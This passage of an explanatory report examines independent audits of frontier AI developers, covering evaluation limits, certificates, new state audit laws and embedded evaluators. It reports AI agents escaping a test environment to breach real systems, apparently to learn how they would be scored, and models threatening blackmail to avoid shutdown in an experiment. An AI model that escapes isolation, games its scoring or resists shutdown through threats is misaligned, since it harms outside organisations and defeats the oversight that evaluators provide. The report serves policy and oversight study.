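Chiodo wants assessors to sample what a model does when nothing suggests that anyone is watching, much as an inspector might make an unannounced visit. For a model already in use, that means reading records of real work. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an assessor would need records of ordinary use as well as tests designed to provoke rare behaviour. Developers hold the records, so reading them again depends on being given access.

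### Why finding nothing proves little

The worst behaviour an assessor finds is a lower limit on the worst a model can do, because more time, a cleverer prompt or better tools might have revealed something worse.

If an assessor runs n independent tests and sees no dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 3,000 clean tests, that is 0.1%, so a model that carries out a million tasks a day could behave dangerously 1,000 times a day. The rate could be higher still if the tests don't resemble real use or the model behaves differently in them.

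Apollo will face this problem at OpenAI when it checks the claim that no model has ever tried to get around its controls in internal use. A single record of an attempt would disprove the claim, but a search limited to selected models and agreed periods can't confirm it. The value of a report that finds no attempts will therefore depend on how much Apollo was able to search.

Alarming results can mislead as well. In 2025 AISI criticised many tests of scheming (covert behaviour against a developer's wishes) for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut them down. The researchers had deliberately closed off the models' other options. The result showed that a model could make such a threat under pressure, but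 not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 some evaluations caused harm. Jefferson Public Radio reports that AI agents attacked real business and government websites while companies were testing the agents' hacking ability. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

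In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations dated back to April, so a faulty test can evidently go unnoticed or unreported for months.

Isolating a test from outside systems is a basic part of an evaluator's job. These failures are direct evidence about two of the best-funded developers, but only indirect evidence about outside assessors, who usually have fewer staff, less computing power and less control over the systems they test. There is therefore no reason to assume that outside assessors would do better. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes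 they did not reach sensitive information in either case.

The Hugging Face investigation also showed how hard it is to examine such an incident afterwards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, from another safety nonprofit, had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these admissions came from the investigators.

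The EPA's rule sets out what auditors of chemical plants must know, but no rule yet does this for assessors of frontier AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few organisations with 20 or 30 employees could manage that, which is a good reason to have several specialised assessors and to state clearly what each did not examine.

### The certificates AI companies display

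AI companies also advertise certificates from conventional auditors. Their system is older and better organised than the assessments by METR or Apollo, with published criteria and rules for auditors, but the certificates cover different questions.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certified company has policies, assigned responsibilities, and procedures for assessing the risks and effects of its AI systems and for reviewing its own work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

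SOC 2 is a type of report that US accountants developed for companies that handle other companies' data. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

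| Document | What it can tell a customer | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a system for managing its AI risks. | Whether a particular model is safe, or anything outside the certificate's scope |
| Accreditation that includes ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification body is competent to audit such systems. | The AI company itself |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The controls were suitably designed on one date. | Whether they worked afterwards |
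| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls worked during the period examined. | What the company's models can do, or would do if someone misused them |

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check that a developer assessed the risk of its agents escaping from a test and that someone approved the assessment, but the standard sets no limit on how often the agents may escape. The audit of the gas detectors at La Porte had the same weakness.

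SOC 2 is more demanding in one respect, because the auditor of a Type 2 report must test whether controls operated. That is useful evidence for a customer who wants to know whether an AI company looks after its files. But Brundage and colleagues found that ordinary security audits were far more developed than outside checks on dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights and attacks that make a model ignore its safeguards.

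Customers should also check which product and which part of the company the auditor examined. A SOC 2 report describes the system, the auditor's tests and any failures found, but companies normally share it only under a confidentiality agreement. The badge on a company's website gives none of these details and looks the same even if the auditor found several failures.

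## What the new AI audit laws and accords require

Private contracts have so far set most of the terms for what an outside assessor may examine at an AI company and publish. In 2026 US lawmakers began to set some of these terms. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

### Where each measure stands

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York also have AI safety laws, but neither requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. This applies to companies that have trained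 a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026.

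The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire such a body or undergo an audit under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. That page's summary still describes a state AI safety commission that legislators removed from the bill. The second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

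Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. They were due to report in November 2026 but do not appear to have published their recommendations yet.

In Virginia, HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how to license AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers in Illinois and California on their bills, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). In New York, a bill on outside verification of AI developers went to a Senate committee in May 2026 (Smith Moses, 2026).

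A federal audit requirement is still a proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote.

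On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as the National Law Review points out.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect in August 2026.

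Unlike these measures, New York City's Local Law 144 has already produced a series of mandatory audits that anyone could check. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain software to select job candidates or staff for promotion.

The table leaves out Virginia's study and the FRONTIER Act, since neither yet places a duty on any auditor or developer.

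| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | EU Code of Practice | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | The developer, on subjects listed in the law | Nobody yet; the state writes criteria for auditors, not for audits | Each company | The developer, within the code's requirements | The city, but with no pass mark |
| Who may audit? | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer | From 2029, registered auditors; designation by the state is optional | Any independent auditor or evaluator | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise and good security | Anyone impartial with no role or financial interest in the tool |
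| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The company being assessed | The company | The developer | The employer or the software's vendor |
| What access does the auditor get? | All materials "reasonably necessary" | SB 813 guarantees none | Not specified | Adequate access to the model and information about it | None guaranteed |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | Information about the auditor; SB 813 does not require publication of audit results | Nothing required | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks | A summary of the results |
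| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Nobody routinely, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself | Nobody |
| What can a false report cost the auditor? | No penalty in the law | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Nothing | No penalty in the code | No specific penalty |

### Audits against the developer's own promises

An Illinois auditor must judge whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10 of the law. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects model weights and manages risks from using its models internally. But the developer writes the framework, and the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety that the developer must commit to in it.

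Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that, in its tests, helps untrained people make a biological weapon, and another promises to consider appropriate measures if a test result is concerning. An auditor could catch the first company breaking its promise, but the second could release almost anything and still get a clean report. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

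Publishing the framework reduces this problem somewhat. Anyone can read it and compare it with other developers' frameworks, and a company that materially changes it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would therefore have grounds to compare a company's public claims with its internal evidence, as METR did when it found the missing survey answer in Anthropic's report. The mandatory audit doesn't cover compliance with the rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because those are in other sections.

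California's SB 53 relies on developers' own frameworks in the same way. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting to regulate could leave people exposed to serious risks. The law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

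This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows the right thresholds, but it works only if the companies make claims that someone can check. One choice the report identifies for California is how detailed the frameworks must be. That will also determine how much an auditor can test. The report doesn't treat SB 53 as sufficient and calls for the state to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

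Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for planning an audit and gathering evidence, but these don't establish what makes a model acceptably safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about AI's main risks, and that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

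An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had the state try to fill this gap by developing standards for assessing AI systems, but legislators removed that task, according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The version described in a California Assembly committee analysis also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which could have gone beyond legal compliance. Under the final law, the state must set criteria for the auditors and convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. These groups could eventually produce testable criteria, though companies that help write the criteria will have an interest in keeping them easy to meet.

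The White House accord calls for an outside auditor to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms work as intended. This is closer to the question that auditors at La Porte failed to ask. However, each company decides what it intends, so a control can work as intended and still be too weak, like a gas alarm set to go off at twice the legal limit.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This would address the weakness in Illinois, where a company can pass an audit by following a lax framework. But it would require the auditor to use much more judgement, so a back-check would be less conclusive. If developers also chose their auditors, they would have a strong reason to look for auditors with a high tolerance for risk.

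### The developer still chooses the auditor

Illinois prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the fee to the audit's result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule on fees and limits them to reasonable market rates. These rules prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

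If an audit costs $1 million a year and the developer would renew the contract four times after a report it liked, the auditor has $4 million of future fees at stake. If a false report had a 5% chance of being discovered, honesty would be more profitable only if discovery cost the auditor more than $80 million. Few organisations of METR's size could pay that much.

From 2027, Illinois requires large developers to file an annual disclosure with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and pay their share of the cost of administering the law. The state could use a similar levy to pay auditors that it assigns to developers, but the law doesn't provide for this. Anthropic has endorsed companies and governments pooling money to pay evaluators, so at least one large developer might not object.

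The legal definitions of competence are also loose. Illinois requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could hire a few such people and put someone else in charge. The EPA's rule for chemical plants is stricter, because whoever leads or conducts the audit must know the type of plant. Illinois does require the report to list everyone who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest, which would help a reader notice an unsuitable team.

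California's designation process could do more to exclude weak auditors, because applicants must describe their qualifications and proposed methods, and the agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise. But designation is voluntary and separate from registration under AB 1405, and Illinois doesn't require its auditors to be designated or registered in California. The first Illinois audits could also begin before California has designated anyone.

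Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's auditor independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, or from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans audits where an auditor's interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, which might still exclude some of the company's recent employees.

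A long ban would shrink an already small pool of experts. People in this field often change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI safety incidents under SB 53. A third writer works at Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI's safety tests. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it, though these moves don't show that the contributors' advice was biased.

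### Access and redactions

An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including complete versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. A developer that refused to provide them would be breaking the law. Most of today's assessors need the developer's permission to see such materials.

The Illinois law gives auditors a right to "materials", but no express right to interview staff, test a model without its safeguards or arrive unannounced. An auditor might persuade a court that some of this access was necessary to judge compliance, but could hardly do so during an audit. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several assessment groups the same access their own safety employees have, which would be considerably more than the law clearly guarantees.

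Developers may also make auditors read documents on the premises and restrict what they write down, copy or take away. Such rules can protect model weights and dangerous technical information from theft. But an auditor who can't keep copies may have little evidence to show later how it reached its conclusion. The law neither requires auditors to keep their working papers nor gives the state a right to inspect them, so Illinois couldn't easily review their work the way the PCAOB reviews financial audits.

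Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This improves on the White House accord, under which a company could announce that it had passed an audit and publish nothing else.

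The law doesn't clearly entitle the state to the full report. The agency and the Attorney General can get access on request, but subject to the same redactions. The law also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state might sometimes obtain one. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex.

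Keeping the full report inside the company reduces the risk of leaks, but it lets the company decide how much of the evidence against it the regulator can read. If a developer redacted as much as Anthropic did from METR's assessment of its research, an official could not tell whether the auditor's conclusion was sound.

### Findings without deadlines, and auditors without penalties

An Illinois report must explain any material departures from the law and recommend improvements where appropriate. Unlike the EPA's rule, the law sets no deadline for the developer to respond, and nobody has to return to check that the developer has fixed the problem. The voluntary accord is also stronger than the Illinois law here, because an independent board committee is supposed to receive the auditors' reports and ensure that the company resolves the problems.

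The accord and the Illinois law could work together. If a developer wrote the accord's commitments into its Illinois framework, then starting in 2028 it would risk a penalty for breaking them. Because of that risk, a cautious lawyer would probably advise against including them.

An unfavourable Illinois report might still give the Attorney General evidence that a developer had not followed its own framework, but the penalties are small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a smaller share for larger companies. If each missed audit counted as one violation, skipping the audit for five years would cost at most $13 million. Five thorough annual audits might cost more than that.

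The EU can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 100 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It could use this power to check an external evaluator's work, but no rule requires it to check a random sample.

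All of these penalties fall on the developer. Illinois's SB 315 requires the lead auditor to sign the report to certify its results, but it sets no penalty for signing a false one. An auditor might still face a claim for fraud or breach of contract under other laws, but a client that received an undeserved clean report has little reason to sue. SB 315 also gives members of the public no right to sue over violations.

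California has done more about dishonest auditors. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. Auditors may not retaliate against their employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. In Illinois the equivalent protection covers only AI developers' employees who handle the risk of safety incidents, so it might not protect a junior auditor who reported a colleague for inventing results.

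AB 1405 exempts accountants who meet certain conditions from some of the register's reporting and independence rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against these accountants. The board has experience disciplining accountants, but it may struggle to judge whether one tested an AI model competently.

Under an early draft of SB 813, state-approved private bodies would have certified AI models, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, and to seek it from the most lenient body. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

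### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 requires the auditor to compare how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and of combinations such as Hispanic women. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and, under this law, keep using the tool. The audit doesn't measure discrimination by age or disability, or whether the tool picks good employees.

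Employers that use the same tool may also share an audit based on their combined data. Suppose ten employers each screen 100 men and 100 women. The tool selects 40 men and 40 women at each of nine employers, but 40 men and only 10 women at the tenth. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is about 0.93 (0.37 ÷ 0.40) in the combined data, but 0.25 at the tenth employer. That employer could publish the combined figure as long as it had contributed its data.

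In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for published audits from 391 employers. They found 18. Only 13 employers had posted the required notice telling applicants about the software. The researchers couldn't establish whether the other employers were breaking the law. It applies only if the software largely replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be ignoring the law.

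Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat these groups about equally, or the published audits may be an unusually favourable selection, since an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two in the first two years. Three-quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

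This was a second check of a regulator's work, and the gap is large even if some of the 17 cases have innocent explanations. It also suggests that the two complaints are poor evidence that employers were complying, because an applicant rejected by software may not know that the software exists, let alone that its audit is missing.

### New York's faults in the newer laws

Illinois has mostly avoided New York's problem with scope because computing power and revenue are much easier to define than how far a recruiter relies on a score. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosures, so anyone can check whether each one has posted an audit report. A developer could still dispute how much computing power it used, but few companies are large enough to qualify, and a regulator could ask each one.

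Developers must send their redacted reports to the state, so the Illinois Attorney General also won't have to wait for a complaint to learn that an audit is missing. Officials still have to read the reports and act on them. New York's department could have found many missing audits by looking at employers' websites.

Like New York's law, Illinois's sets no pass mark. New York's does prescribe the measurement, so readers can compare employers' impact ratios. Illinois auditors will judge companies against different frameworks, so two companies found in substantial compliance may have very different levels of safety.

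California's register could end up depending on complaints, as New York has. The people most likely to notice a bad audit work for the auditor or its client, and both may prefer to keep quiet. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate alleged violations, but the agency would need to run its own checks to find false reports that nobody complains about.

Lawmakers and researchers disagree about how much legal pressure helps. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, argues that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. New York's experience partly supports both views. Employers had little reason to do more than a weak law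 demanded, and many may have done less because the city rarely checked.

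## Designing AI audits that resist false assurance

Under the Illinois law, a developer writes its own safety criteria, hires its own auditor and can redact much of the report. Researchers, evaluators and AI companies have proposed ways to fix these weaknesses, and companies have begun to try a few of them. Each proposal addresses only some causes of false assurance, so a reliable system would need several of them.

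### Four levels of assurance

A clean report on an AI model may rest on three weeks of testing from outside the company or on years of access to its records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work at one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and state the level in their reports so that readers can see the difference.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it still has to assume | When feasible | Rough cost |
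|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | What the company says is true | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems for several months, samples of training logs, incident records, and staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not trying to deceive it | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
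| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and internal messages about safety, over several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the hardware, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

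The dates are forecasts made in January 2026 that assume heavy investment, and the researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can expose careless work, or a company that reported only its best results. It probably wouldn't expose a fraud like the one at PIP, because the auditor assumes that the company is honest. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should catch even fairly small hidden training runs, which an agreement between the United States and China might require.

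Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can correctly pass a well-guarded public chatbot while the developer uses a riskier model internally or sells one customer a version with weaker safeguards. Testing the chatbot does not show how well the company protects the model's weights either, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards.

One way to find undisclosed systems is to check how the company used its computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the declared models account for only 70, the auditor can ask about the other 30. Schmitt wanted TÜV Rheinland to similarly compare PIP's silicone purchases with its implants. The comparison is harder with chips because they may have been idle. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors at lower assurance levels to take claims about computing on trust.

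As in other audits, a higher assurance level doesn't make up for weak criteria. A company could also advertise an AAL-2 audit of one product as if it covered all its products, so the level should always appear with a list of the systems examined.

### Conclusions that lapse when the model changes

Because developers change their models often, Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the model version, safety settings and type of use it depends on. The conclusion would lapse or be reviewed when one of these changes materially. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated tests would monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

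If a developer changes its system every week and each change has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance of at least one such break within a year is 65%. An annual certificate would then be wrong more often than not by the time it expired, unless someone noticed and repaired the damage.

It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should cancel its audit certificate, because the field has no agreed threshold. If every change cancels the certificate, the developer will almost never have a valid one, and customers will learn to ignore warnings that it has lapsed. If the developer decides which changes are material, it can keep its certificate valid by calling a major change minor. The auditor could instead list the changes that cancel the certificate before the audit begins, and run a short automatic test after every other change.

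### Who assigns and pays the auditor

Illinois already bans audit fees that depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues consider such a ban insufficient. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the auditee to pay.

A common safeguard in financial auditing is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This limit works poorly for frontier AI. If the industry consisted of five equally large developers, an auditor with all of them as its only clients would get 20% of its income from each. To stay under 15%, it would need at least seven equal clients, so it would have to find other kinds of work. That would be easy for an accounting or consulting firm, but perhaps not for a specialist such as Apollo.

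Donors can pay instead. METR takes no money from the companies for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for a number of AAL-3 audits at several million dollars a year each. But donors have interests too, and they can stop giving. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) that many evaluation groups grew out of one network of philanthropists concerned about AI's dangers, and share funders and staff with the industry. Two evaluators with the same main donor may not be independent of each other, which matters if one back-checks the other, though these ties don't show that the groups' findings are wrong.

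A compulsory levy would provide steadier funding. If an audit cost $5 million a year, five developers would owe $25 million in total. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the Illinois law covers, would pay 1% of its revenue.

A levy does little good if the developer still picks the auditor. Random assignment worked as part of the reform in Gujarat, but several dozen firms were available there. Suppose only six organisations could audit frontier developers, and each had an independent 50% chance of a conflict of interest with any given developer. Each developer would then have an 11% chance of having fewer than two eligible auditors, too few for random assignment. With five developers, there would be a 44% chance that at least one had too few.

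The regulator could improve the draw by splitting the audit into parts, such as hacking, biology and the developer's management. A conflict of interest would then exclude an organisation from only one part of one audit, and small specialists could enter. Brundage and colleagues also favour combining specialists, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. The lead should hold no shares in the developer. Someone who recently left the developer could still advise on a narrow technical question, because a long ban on all former employees would exclude too many people who understand the work.

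### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. An embedded evaluator can watch staff make decisions and ask them about anything missing from the documents. This addresses the problem of auditors seeing only what the auditee has prepared.

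The companies and evaluators then had to negotiate the terms. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One worry was that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observation could stop staff from speaking freely. The ban on working at two developers at once seems reasonable but would shrink an already small pool of experts.

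Ten days later Anthropic granted METR broad access and gave up its veto over METR's reports. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides establish a working relationship. New evaluators therefore have the least freedom while they are hoping to move up a tier, and may worry that a harsh report would hurt their chances.

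Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture has the staff and money that small nonprofits lack, but an unfavourable report could cost it much more than the evaluation fee. Financial auditors had the same conflict of interest when they sold consulting to the companies they audited, as Andersen did at Enron.

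OpenAI's programme is more limited. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will control its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

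Other terms of the pilot would be worth copying. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report without redactions, so managers can't keep a serious finding from it. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already work under a similar rule. It gives the company a reason to cooperate, because hiding a document may hurt it more than disclosing it would.

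None of OpenAI's four pilot assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi notes. That is the main question an Illinois auditor will have to answer from 2028, so the pilots provide little practice for that audit.

The assessors may also struggle to get candid information from staff. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who hear both versions may decide to say nothing. Any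 employee should be able to contact an embedded evaluator confidentially and with legal protection.

Rotating embedded evaluators regularly could keep them from growing too close to the company's staff, but an evaluator who leaves after six months has only just learned where to look for problems. A second team that stays outside the company and reviews the embedded team's evidence may be better protection.

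### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its standard, AEF-1. Payment must not depend on the findings, evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and they should be free to choose their methods. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

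Common terms are useful because companies now negotiate a different contract with each evaluator. If one evaluator insists on publishing freely and another doesn't, the company can hire the second. A shared standard removes that option only if every evaluator keeps to it, even when a large developer offers less favorable terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and evaluators, calls for embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. It asks companies to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet at Anthropic.

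*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, consulted for it or have a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the developer during the assessment and writes a favourable report. The standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors to an evaluator may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

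Most of these gaps are easy to close. The EPA's rule for chemical plants already bans auditors from taking a job with the plant's owner for two years after the report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because an evaluator who discloses conflicts of interest may still hope to be invited back. Removing that incentive would require a legal right of access, or a regulator that decides which evaluators return.

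### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

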